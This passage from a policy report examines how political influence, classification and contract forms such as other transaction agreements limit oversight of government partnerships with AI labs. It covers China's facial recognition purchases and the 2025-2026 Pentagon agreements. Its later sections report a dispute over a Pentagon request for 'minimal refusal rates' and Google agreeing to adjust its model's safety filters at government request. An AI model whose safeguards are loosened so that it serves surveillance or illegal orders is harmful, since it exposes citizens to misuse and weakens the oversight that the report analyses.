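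An earlier working paper by the same team, *Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016), used close elections instead. A company that backed a narrow winner is probably much like one that backed a narrow loser, except that the politician it supported is in office. The team found that firms with influence won more and larger contracts, with weaker competition and looser oversight.

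Bain's work for the South African tax authority followed a similar course. But a low bid followed by a higher price isn't proof of favoritism, because needs change during a long project and honest suppliers renegotiate too. Reviews of AI contracts should cover the amendments as well as the original award, especially since the technology changes so quickly that there will nearly always be a plausible reason to amend.

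### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Those studies concern ordinary industries. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied AI itself, asking whether facial recognition helps China's government control the population and whether the government's purchases help the companies that make it. They combined three kinds of records:

- 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, which an automated database had extracted from news reports and which include protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts;
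- almost three million government contracts, from which they picked out those between police or other security agencies and 7,837 facial recognition firms;
- the official register of new software, which shows how many products each firm released.

One contract, from a police department in Heilongjiang Province, was for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest led local governments to buy more facial recognition. They compared each prefecture (the level of government below a province) with itself over time, adjusting for local income, population and government revenue. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varied, purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

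Something else, such as a local economic boom, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used differences in the weather. When unrest is spreading across China, a thunderstorm in one city may change whether people there protest, but it is unlikely to affect the police's software purchases in any other way. If purchases still follow the unrest that the weather predicts, then unrest is probably the cause. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere that day.

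The resulting estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, but it depends partly on how the software randomly divides the data. Across 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24. Weather also predicted unrest well only in combination with unrest elsewhere, so the method would fail if stormy places reacted differently to national unrest for some other reason. Still, both approaches indicate that unrest led to purchases, and the smaller figure is probably nearer the truth.

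It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually favors unrest had less effect in places that already owned more facial recognition. An additional standard deviation of the technology reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and by at least half where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside public security. The result for those agencies counts against the idea that well-run or technologically advanced cities simply have less unrest.

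This is the weakest part of the study. Although the weather is random, cities did not acquire facial recognition at random, and those that bought a lot of it may also have become more repressive in other ways. The estimate for facial recognition without cameras is also only borderline significant in some versions. Officials who buy surveillance tools may also suppress news of protests, which would make unrest appear to fall. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are, so censorship probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

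Police departments that bought the AI technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small example of AI reducing the number of people a government needs to keep control, even without robot soldiers.

### What the contracts did for the companies

Beraja and colleagues then followed firms after their first contract with a security agency in a place where unrest had recently been above average. Within two years, these firms had released about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the additional products were for commercial customers. The firms' output had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts, which makes it less likely that the agencies had picked companies that were already growing quickly.

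Any government contract might have had the same effect, so Beraja and colleagues also compared these firms with others whose first contract came from a different kind of agency in a similar place. The security contractors still released more software. In one version of the analysis, which adjusts for firm size and contract value, the difference shrinks to about four products and is no longer statistically significant, though it remains significant when they use weather to predict unrest. They argue that adjusting for contract value removes part of the effect they want to measure, since money is one of the things a contract provides.

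The other likely benefit is data, since a company that runs a police system may get access to huge numbers of faces, and what it learns from them can also improve a product for shops. Security contractors were also more likely to start exporting, but only about 1 percent of firms with politically motivated contracts exported at all, so that result depends on very few companies. The number of products is also a weak measure of their quality.

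Together, the two halves of the study describe a cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI makes later unrest less likely, and the contracts help companies develop more AI that the police can buy. Beraja and colleagues measured the two halves separately, so the complete cycle is an inference. They did not test whether the software that firms developed after winning contracts reduced later unrest. They also caution that AI is not the main source of China's political stability, and that repression is not the main source of its AI innovation.

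Such a relationship doesn't require collusion. The police wanted control, the companies wanted business, and the contracts were in a government database. It is also unclear whether the companies became harder to restrain, since the Chinese state can still seize their property. Beraja and colleagues point out that the US military's support for early internet research also helped both the state and industry, so mutual reinforcement isn't necessarily sinister. Still, a government and an AI company could make each other steadily more powerful without either having planned it. An American lab could benefit similarly if a government contract gave it data or computing power that improved its commercial models.

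### From averages to a particular lab

The 94 additional tariff exemptions might reflect a slight preference for Republican donors across thousands of decisions, or a few dozen blatant favors among otherwise honest ones. Because the estimate is an average, nobody can tell from it which companies would have been denied exemptions without their donations. A prosecutor would need evidence about a particular application, such as an email or a witness.

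These methods also need many cases, and there are only a handful of leading AI labs. Suppose two of four labs donate to the president's party and two of the four win a large contract. If the government drew the winners at random, both donors would still win one time in six. Even a perfect match between donations and contracts would therefore be weak statistical evidence. Researchers could instead study thousands of smaller AI purchases by different agencies, but the results would mostly describe ordinary software suppliers and might not apply to the few agreements that mattered most.

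All of these studies depend on public records. Companies must disclose much of their political spending, and governments publish many of their contracts, so economists can compare the two. They can't do this when a lab quietly lends an unreleased model to an official, or when the government classifies a contract.

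## How classification keeps boards, legislators and courts from seeing a partnership

Classifying a contract restricts who may read it, who may ask about it and what a judge can do with it, and some overseers lose much more oversight power than others. In one hypothetical deployment, a lab lets the US Defense Department run an unreleased model on a classified network. The stated purpose is to help plan cyber operations abroad, which is lawful and probably useful. The lab's chief executive and a few senior officials also have an understanding, not reflected in the paperwork, that the president's advisers will use the model to study domestic opponents and that the lab will get a bigger contract in return.

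### The company's board

A company can do classified work only if the government clears it and some of its managers. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) put the rules into the Code of Federal Regulations. One of them, eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, requires the company to have a senior manager who stays fully informed of its classified operations and can't delegate accountability for them. It also requires a security officer and an official who watches for insider threats. The eCFR rule on eligibility requires clearances for all three roles, though one employee may fill more than one role. In the example, the senior manager is probably the chief executive or a close deputy.

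Even a director with a security clearance needs an official reason to see a particular program, and the agency running it decides who has one. If the government refuses a director a clearance, courts seldom review the decision, because the Supreme Court in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) treated such judgments as the executive branch's responsibility.

The government can require the other directors to get clearances too, or it can let the company formally exclude them. To exclude a director, the board affirms that the person will have no access to the classified information and holds no position that would let them "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" in classified contracts. The board can also exclude a director from the higher levels only, so that the director sees Secret material but not Top Secret.

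A board resolution that excludes certain directors from classified work is sensible for a lab with a foreign investor on its board, or a director who doesn't want a background investigation. With it, the company assures the government that neither can steer the work. But the resolution also prevents them from restraining how the company performs the contract.

The board still has some power. It can refuse to pass the resolution, or insist that two independent directors get clearances before the lab accepts any classified work. It can replace the chief executive, and it will normally see the total revenue. But it can't make the government admit those directors to this program, so officials help decide which directors can watch the company's dealings with them.

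Security inspections don't replace oversight by boards, legislators and courts, because they check only whether a company protects its secrets. Government reviewers inspect the company, and the company inspects itself at least once a year. A lab that used its model to study the president's opponents could pass every inspection if it did the work on a well-guarded network.

### The company's accounts

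Auditors might still notice something odd in the books. The U.S. *Securities Exchange Act of 1934* requires companies with publicly registered securities to record their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, and to have controls that stop employees from spending money without authority. A privately held lab may have no such duty.

Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act has included a national security exception since 1977. The act's record-keeping duties don't apply to someone who is cooperating with the head of a responsible agency on that person's specific written directive, issued under presidential authority. Each directive must set out the facts that justify it, and it expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing. The agency keeps a complete file of the directives and sends the House and Senate intelligence committees a summary every October 1.

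*Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), an unsigned draft of the exception, explains that without the exception, a public company that helped with a secret project might have to choose between revealing the project to its accountants and breaking the law. The draft was narrower than the final text. It covered only lawful cooperation, and only where ordinary records would be likely to disclose classified information. It also required the president to certify every year that the directives complied with the law. Congress dropped those conditions and added the summary for its own committees.

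The president doesn't have to approve directives personally. President Bush assigned this task to the director of national intelligence in a memo of May 5, 2006, published in the Federal Register as *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006). Salon's *Secrets or lies, and maybe both* (2006) called the memo "rather cryptic", since it cites the section number without explaining what the section does. The timing attracted suspicion because six days later *USA Today* revealed that the NSA was collecting phone records. But the memo names no company and could equally have been a routine delegation.

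Even a directive might not allow the lab to invent entries. The exception lifts only the duties to keep records and controls, and a separate paragraph of the act forbids anyone to knowingly falsify a company's books. On a plain reading, the lab could describe the deployment vaguely but could not record it as a sale of something else.

Investors would learn little about a classified partnership. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a company to submit possibly classified material to the relevant department before including it in a filing. Officials therefore see the disclosure before shareholders do and can tell the company what to leave out.

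### Congress

Legislators have a clearer legal right than boards or courts to know about a partnership, but how many of them find out depends on how officials categorize the work.

The Defense Department might run the deployment as a special access program, which restricts information more tightly than its classification level alone would. Under the U.S. Code, the department must notify the armed services and appropriations committees and then wait 30 days before starting such a program. If the defense secretary decides that including certain details in a report would harm national security, only the chair and the senior minority member of each panel receive them. There are six panels, counting the two defense subcommittees, so at most twelve legislators would see those details. The department also had to send Congress annual reports on these programs, including costs and milestones, but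 that requirement ended in December 2021, according to a note in the Code. The Code sets similar reporting and waiver rules for other departments' secret programs.

An intelligence agency would follow a different procedure if it used the model for covert action, which means trying to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written finding that the action is necessary and important to national security. The finding must list the government agencies involved and disclose whether outsiders will take part. Contractors don't count as outsiders, so a finding could cover the lab's model without mentioning the lab.

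Normally the president reports the finding to both intelligence committees before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. This "Gang of Eight" procedure dates from 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. The Congressional Research Service (2019) says observers described the limited notices of one earlier period as oral and often cursory.

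Congress tightened the procedure in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for limiting access and, every 180 days, either renew those reasons or open the finding to the full committees. The president must also tell all committee members that a restricted finding exists and give them a general description of it, so a minority member can at least start asking questions.

The rules on covert action mostly don't apply to military cyber operations. The definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, and Congress specified in 2018 that these include secret military operations in cyberspace. The armed services committees receive separate notices of sensitive military cyber operations.

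The law bars covert actions meant to influence American politics or public opinion, so the hidden half of the example would be illegal if officials called it a covert action. But all of these notices come from the officials whose conduct they are supposed to expose, and officials misusing the model would probably report the cyber planning and leave out the rest.

Besides receiving the notices, the intelligence committees may demand documents about a covert action, including its legal basis. Under the U.S. Code (2014), the intelligence oversight law does not permit officials to withhold information from the committees on the ground that sharing it would be an unauthorized disclosure. But the law on covert action qualifies the duty to inform the committees with "due regard" for protecting sensitive matters, and administrations have relied on such language to withhold information.

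Control of spending is harder to evade, because an agency can't spend money on an intelligence activity that Congress has refused to fund. But this control works best for expensive programs. If a lab provided its model for a nominal price, there would be little money to trace.

Legislators who learn a secret may be unable to evaluate it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress who knew about the NSA's warrantless surveillance, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff. The program continued. A legislator told about an AI model under the same conditions would be in a worse position, because someone would have to test the model or read its logs to find out what it was doing.

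A legislator who was sure of the facts could make them public. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the Constitution protected such legislative acts from prosecution. The legislator's colleagues could still vote to punish the disclosure, and the executive might share less information afterward.

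Agencies also have inspectors general, who investigate from the inside and report to Congress. The defense secretary can stop the department's inspector general from investigating certain intelligence and operational matters on national security grounds, but Congress must then be notified, so legislators would know roughly where to look.

### Contracts and the public

Even without classification, the lab and the Pentagon can avoid much of the usual scrutiny by using an other transaction agreement, a form of defense contract for prototypes that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines a prototype broadly enough to include a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", which covers most military uses of a commercial AI model. The exemption has a reasonable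 purpose, since companies that mostly sell to the public often find ordinary procurement too slow and burdensome.

What officials must tell Congress depends on the expected cost, including all options:

| Agreement | Internal approval | Notice to Congress under this law |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, up to $100 million | No special determination | None |
| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | Written determination by the head of the contracting office or agency director | None |
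| Prototype, over $500 million | Written determination by a senior procurement official or agency director | At least 30 days beforehand |
| Follow-on production, over $100 million | Written determination by a senior official | When the official uses the authority |

So a $400 million prototype could go ahead without advance notice under this law, though the notice rules for secret programs would still apply. Officials are supposed to hold a competition for the prototype where practicable. If they do and the prototype succeeds, they may give the lab the production work without another competition, which would be a convenient way to deliver the bigger contract in the example.

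Agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, examine the companies' records. But a company is exempt if it made no other agreement allowing a government audit in the year before, so a lab new to government work might be exempt. Officials can also waive the requirement, but they must first tell Congress and the GAO why.

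Journalists could request the agreement under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws*, anyone may request an executive agency's records, and the agency must justify withholding them if sued. At least three of the act's nine exemptions could apply here, including those for properly classified records and for trade secrets and confidential business information. Agencies sometimes use the classification exemption to avoid even confirming that a record exists. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the business exemption can cover whatever a company customarily keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy.

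Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers information that another statute protects. One such statute applies to other transactions and shields proposals for five years, along with business plans and technical information that a company submits in confidence. It does not list the signed agreement. A persistent requester therefore has a decent chance of getting at least part of an unclassified agreement, perhaps with the price and technical terms blacked out, but will probably get nothing if officials classify it.

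### The courts

If a lab claims that officials promised it a contract and never delivered, it probably can't sue. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of William Lloyd sought pay that President Lincoln had allegedly promised him for spying behind Confederate lines. The Supreme Court threw out the case because the existence of such a contract was a secret. It unanimously reaffirmed the rule in 2005, when two former spies sued the CIA. The Court made the rule for espionage, and a court might not extend it to every classified software contract. But even where the rule doesn't apply, a lab chief could hardly ask a judge to enforce the hidden part of the bargain, so the partners would have to rely on trust or threats, like the allies in Boix and Svolik's model of dictatorship.

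If officials used the model to monitor a citizen, that citizen would face other obstacles in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government was intercepting their messages or was certain to do so. People under secret surveillance can rarely show this because the government holds the proof.

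If the citizen got past that stage, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which took its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in a B-29 bomber crash wanted the Air Force's accident report, and the Supreme Court justices allowed the government to withhold it without reading it themselves. To invoke the privilege, a department head must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim. The judge must then decide whether disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security, but does not always have to read the document to do so.

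The Air Force later declassified the report, which described maintenance failures. The families said it contained no military secrets and accused the government of deceiving the court. An appeals court disagreed in 2005, partly because details that look harmless now might have been useful to an enemy in the early Cold War. That is a fair point, but the case also shows how hard it is to prove, even half a century later, that officials have misused the privilege.

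The closest precedent for suing an AI lab is *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010). Five men alleged that Jeppesen, a subsidiary of Boeing, had planned flights on which the CIA took them to countries where interrogators tortured them. They sued only the company, but the government intervened and claimed the state secrets privilege. A federal appeals court dismissed the case by 6 votes to 5. The majority thought the men might be able to prove some of their claims with public evidence, but that Jeppesen could not defend itself without an unacceptable risk of revealing secrets. It suggested that Congress could instead investigate the allegations or compensate the men. The dissenters wanted the trial judge to go through the evidence piece by piece before deciding whether to dismiss the case.

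AT&T and other phone companies needed a special law in 2008 to end the suits against them. An AI lab might not need one if a court followed *Jeppesen* and dismissed the suit under the state secrets privilege. But the privilege belongs to the government, so the lab could not count on a later administration to claim it.

In criminal cases, prosecutors can't use secrecy to deprive a defendant of evidence needed for a fair trial. Since 1980, judges have been able to approve unclassified substitutes for secret documents. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to the president.

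### Employees

Suppose an engineer at the lab is fixing a fault on the classified network and finds opposition politicians' names in the model's instructions. She can lawfully report this in several ways. The industrial security rules provide government hotlines, mainly for reporting security problems, that contractors' employees can use "without fear of reprisal". She can also go to an inspector general. Under a 1998 law, people who work for intelligence agencies, including contractors' staff, can take an "urgent concern" to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it on to the intelligence committees.

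Her protection against being fired depends on the kind of work involved. One statute protects employees of defense contractors who report lawbreaking to legislators, inspectors general or certain other officials, but it excludes most intelligence work, which has a separate and narrower law. The defense statute may also exclude work under other transaction agreements, because it covers employees of contractors and grantees, and the law authorizing these agreements describes them as transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants". She would need a lawyer to tell her which protection applied, and the lawyer would need a clearance before she could discuss the details.

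Giving the same information to a journalist could send her to prison for up to ten years under the Espionage Act, which has no defense for disclosures in the public interest. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor's employee who sent a news outlet a classified report on Russian election hacking, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison. A 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking. An employee who suspects this can challenge the classification internally, but she can't safely act on her own judgment that it is improper.

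These channels sometimes work. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general found that a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president was credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and they got it within weeks. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

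### Are cleared overseers enough?

Governments and labs have strong reasons to keep much of the lawful deployment secret. If the model has found flaws in a rival's military software, publishing them would let the rival fix them and could help criminals attack hospitals that run the same software. Details of the system could also reveal an informant or help a foreign spy steal the model. If a lab had to disclose all its government work, it might reasonably refuse to do any.

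Defenders of the present system add that the public doesn't need to see classified programs as long as its representatives do. Legislators from both parties, inspectors general and judges can examine a program without disclosing it. People inside the system have also forced changes before, as Justice Department officials did in 2004 when they threatened to resign over a program that the public had never heard of.

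That argument requires cleared overseers to be independent, informed and able to do the work, and events since January 2025 have weakened it on each count. That month President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had examined PRISM, leaving the board without a quorum. In June 2025, after an early assessment of US strikes on Iran leaked, the administration said it would share less classified information with Congress. Leaks are a problem, but the restriction also affected legislators who had leaked nothing.

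Party control can also limit oversight by Congress. Republicans won both chambers in 2024, so the committee chairs, who largely control subpoenas, belonged to the president's party. Unusual contracts have also been difficult to track. As late as December 2024, Congress had to order the Pentagon to set up a process for tracking the number and value of "other transaction" awards to small businesses and to companies new to defense work.

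One office now also holds several of these responsibilities. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead a new federal AI task force, which will consult AI companies, public interest groups and others. The director of national intelligence must also keep the intelligence committees informed of covert actions. If Bush's 2006 memo is still in force, the director can also use the president's authority to issue directives exempting companies from record-keeping requirements. Clayton could therefore promote cooperation with an AI lab, exempt it from those requirements and report to Congress on the result. Combs (2026), in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, notes that Clayton used to chair the SEC, which enforces those requirements, and so should know better than most what oversight is lost through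 an exemption. Nothing public suggests that Clayton has issued one to an AI lab.

Cleared overseers would probably be enough if a program's managers reported honestly and the overseers could test the model themselves. They are much less reliable against the arrangement in the example, because the few people entitled to know would first have to suspect that the official account was incomplete.

### Which checks survive

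| Check | Effect of classification | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded directors and shareholders | Removed | The board can still refuse the work or replace the chief executive |
| Freedom of Information requests | Mostly removed | Unclassified agreements, often with parts blacked out |
| Lawsuits by people the model harms | Mostly removed | Cases that both sides can argue without secrets |
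| Company records | Narrowed, if an agency head issues a directive | The ban on knowing falsification, and a yearly summary for Congress |
| Congressional committees | Narrowed, sometimes to eight or twelve people | Demands for documents, and control of spending |
| Inspectors general | Narrowed | Congress learns if the defense secretary blocks an inquiry |
| Employees | Narrowed | Reports to cleared officials, with uneven protection |
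| Legislators' right to speak in Congress | Remains | The chamber can punish its own members |
| Criminal law | Remains | Prosecutors who answer to the president |

The secrecy also weakens over time. The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK agreed to keep no documents, but modern rules require signed findings, written reasons for limiting access and a file of every directive to a company. A new president or a hostile committee could reconstruct much of the official program from those papers. The papers would not record the understanding about domestic opponents, though the model's logs might show it if nobody had deleted them.

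## What the Pentagon's AI contracts show

Some of the paperwork behind the Pentagon's partnerships with AI labs is public. On July 14, 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The office wanted the labs to help build AI agents for warfighting, intelligence and office work (CDAO, 2025).

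All four were prototype other transaction agreements, so most procurement rules did not apply. Each was also too small to require advance notice to Congress under the law that authorizes such agreements. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, lists three of the agreements in *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). It initially committed $1,999,998 to each of the three, or 1 percent of the maximum. One notice names AIQ Phase LLC, apparently the entity through which xAI signed, but doesn't mention xAI.

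OpenAI's agreement had started a month earlier, on June 16, with the same initial sum. By the end of March 2026, amendments had extended it by a year and raised its recorded value by one dollar, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts. The database may miss classified spending and purchases made through other contracts. Still, immediate payment was probably not the main attraction for the labs, because the production work that can follow a successful prototype could be worth much more.

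### What the labs agreed to do

Most of the detail comes from more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept and the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, is based on those pages.

All four agreements have a clause on sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon may give the labs test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs provide their best language models, briefings on how those models perform and where the technology is heading, and feedback on the department's AI strategy. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Some of the briefings are classified. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies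 take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

Much of this is what any buyer of complicated equipment would want. An air force expects the maker of a new aircraft to train its crews and explain what the next model will do. The advice on strategy deserves more suspicion, because a lab that helps decide how the military will use AI also helps decide how much the military will buy. Ordinary procurement rules limit when a contractor can compete for work whose requirements it helped write. Those rules don't automatically cover other transaction agreements, though the parties may have agreed to similar limits.

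The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She argued that the labs' forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have emphasized risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The labs know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, so it makes sense to ask them. But if officials ask nobody else, the result could be regulatory capture, even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

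Later versions of the agreements added deliverables whose descriptions the government blacked out, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. These deliverables could be anything from a cyber tool to an accounting system. If The Intercept challenged the redactions, a judge in the Freedom of Information case could read the hidden passages.

### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

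In June 2025 the Army also commissioned four current and former technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir; and Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta. They were to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year.

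The ceremony took place on June 13, three days before OpenAI's agreement began. No public evidence connects the two events, though the timing looks bad. A different part of the department awarded the contract, and the database entry lists it as competitively awarded. The Army said it would keep the new officers away from projects that could benefit them or their employers.

The commissions have a precedent from 1942, when the Army made William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, a lieutenant general to help direct war production. Knudsen had already left the company, whereas Weil, Sankar and Bosworth kept their jobs. A serving executive who advises the Army learns what it wants and gets to know its decision-makers, even if he never discusses a contract. But the commissions would be an unlikely way to hide a bargain, because the men were sworn in publicly, with photographers present.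 Officers also swear to support the Constitution and must refuse clearly illegal orders.

### What "any lawful use" means

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Defense One, 2026). A company that accepts this wording can't forbid the military from using its AI for lawful purposes. Hegseth's memo also told the department to use models without "usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) interprets this instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

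The case for the rule rests on democratic accountability. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said one private company could not be in charge of the military's rules and policies. A lab that could veto a lawful operation would have a power that no legislature gave it, and voters could not remove the lab's head as they can remove a president.

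However, the "lawful use" standard permits a lot. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to it in a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, pointing out that no law bans the department from using lethal autonomous weapons and that the department regularly buys commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data (Warren 2026). Tillipman argues that the government is also the first to interpret the law, and often nobody else does before it acts. A court might disagree months later, but only if someone entitled to sue found out what the government had done. The standard is weakest against executive aggrandizement, because a leader who changes the law step by step also changes what the AI may lawfully do.

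### OpenAI's classified contract

OpenAI amended its agreement on February 27, 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Chief executive Sam Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". Under the amendment, OpenAI engineers work inside the military to help staff set up and use the system, and may go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field. A section headed "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out.

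The engineers could help an official get around reluctant civil servants, but each would also be a potential witness to misuse, with an employer outside the chain of command. How well they could check misuse depends on what they can see and whom they are allowed to tell, which the redacted section might specify.

OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) the day after signing. It named three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. But the published text permits "all lawful purposes", and it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, but OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing,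 so a later change would not loosen the limits. Outsiders can't check this without the full text.

OpenAI relies more on its control of the technology. The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field, and the company operates the filters and monitoring around them. Tillipman thinks these controls may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because a filter can stop a forbidden use before it happens, while a contract dispute comes afterward. OpenAI could cancel the contract over a violation, but only after it had happened. It is unclear which contract term prevails if a filter blocks something lawful. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped the government would keep working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

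Within days, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's stricter position, and some users were boycotting OpenAI. On March 2, OpenAI published new wording that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including using purchased data to deliberately track them. It added that the National Security Agency and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use its services. The amendment was reportedly still unsigned the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

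This wording would plainly cover an official who ordered the model to monitor a president's critics. It is less clear whether it would cover an analysis with another stated purpose that happens to produce information on the same people. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could nullify the prohibition, because compliance would depend on how officials described the task. Still, public pressure improved the published terms in less than a week, which could not have happened if OpenAI had kept them all secret.

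### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Commercial AI models refuse many questions about weapons and hacking, so the Pentagon had an ordinary reason to want a model that refused less often. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's agreement that was among the documents released to The Intercept. OpenAI apparently accepted P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on February 6.

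OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. It says the released text was an early Pentagon draft, and that the department removed the wording after the company rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received has the word "draft" on it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

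A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, later said the phrase was not in any current contract with OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. His statement would be true even if the February 6 version had contained the phrase, because the parties changed the contract again three weeks later. OpenAI's denial is broader and would be easier to disprove. A filing mistake is quite plausible, since a draft and a final version can carry the same number. The Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the signed P00003 with that passage visible.

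Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a low overall refusal rate. If AI takes over work from soldiers and civil servants, it also needs to refuse illegal orders. An overall rate counts declining to explain how a missile works the same as declining to compile a list of journalists' sources. The clause might have distinguished between the two in the surrounding text, which is heavily redacted. If OpenAI rejected the wording, the episode should lower suspicion of collusion.

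### Google's and xAI's deals

xAI, Elon Musk's company, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard before OpenAI signed. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported its agreement on February 23, when Anthropic's Claude was still the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems. xAI has published no contract terms comparable to OpenAI's, so it isn't clear whether it kept any control over its model's safeguards.

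Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified work on April 27. The government may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware. The contract says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google cannot veto how officials use it, according to an anonymous source cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, calling the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

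The power to change the safety settings probably matters more than the contracts' wording on surveillance. OpenAI says it controls its own safeguards, so an official who wanted them lowered would have to persuade the company, and several people there would learn of the request. Google appears to have agreed in advance to help change its settings. Officials can have good reasons to ask for this, for instance when a filter stops military analysts from examining malware. But an outsider who saw only that Google had changed a setting could not tell whether the reason was good or sinister.

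In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software for voice-controlled drone swarms. It also openly defends the classified deal, telling employees that it "proudly" works with the military.

### Cooperation, pressure or collusion?

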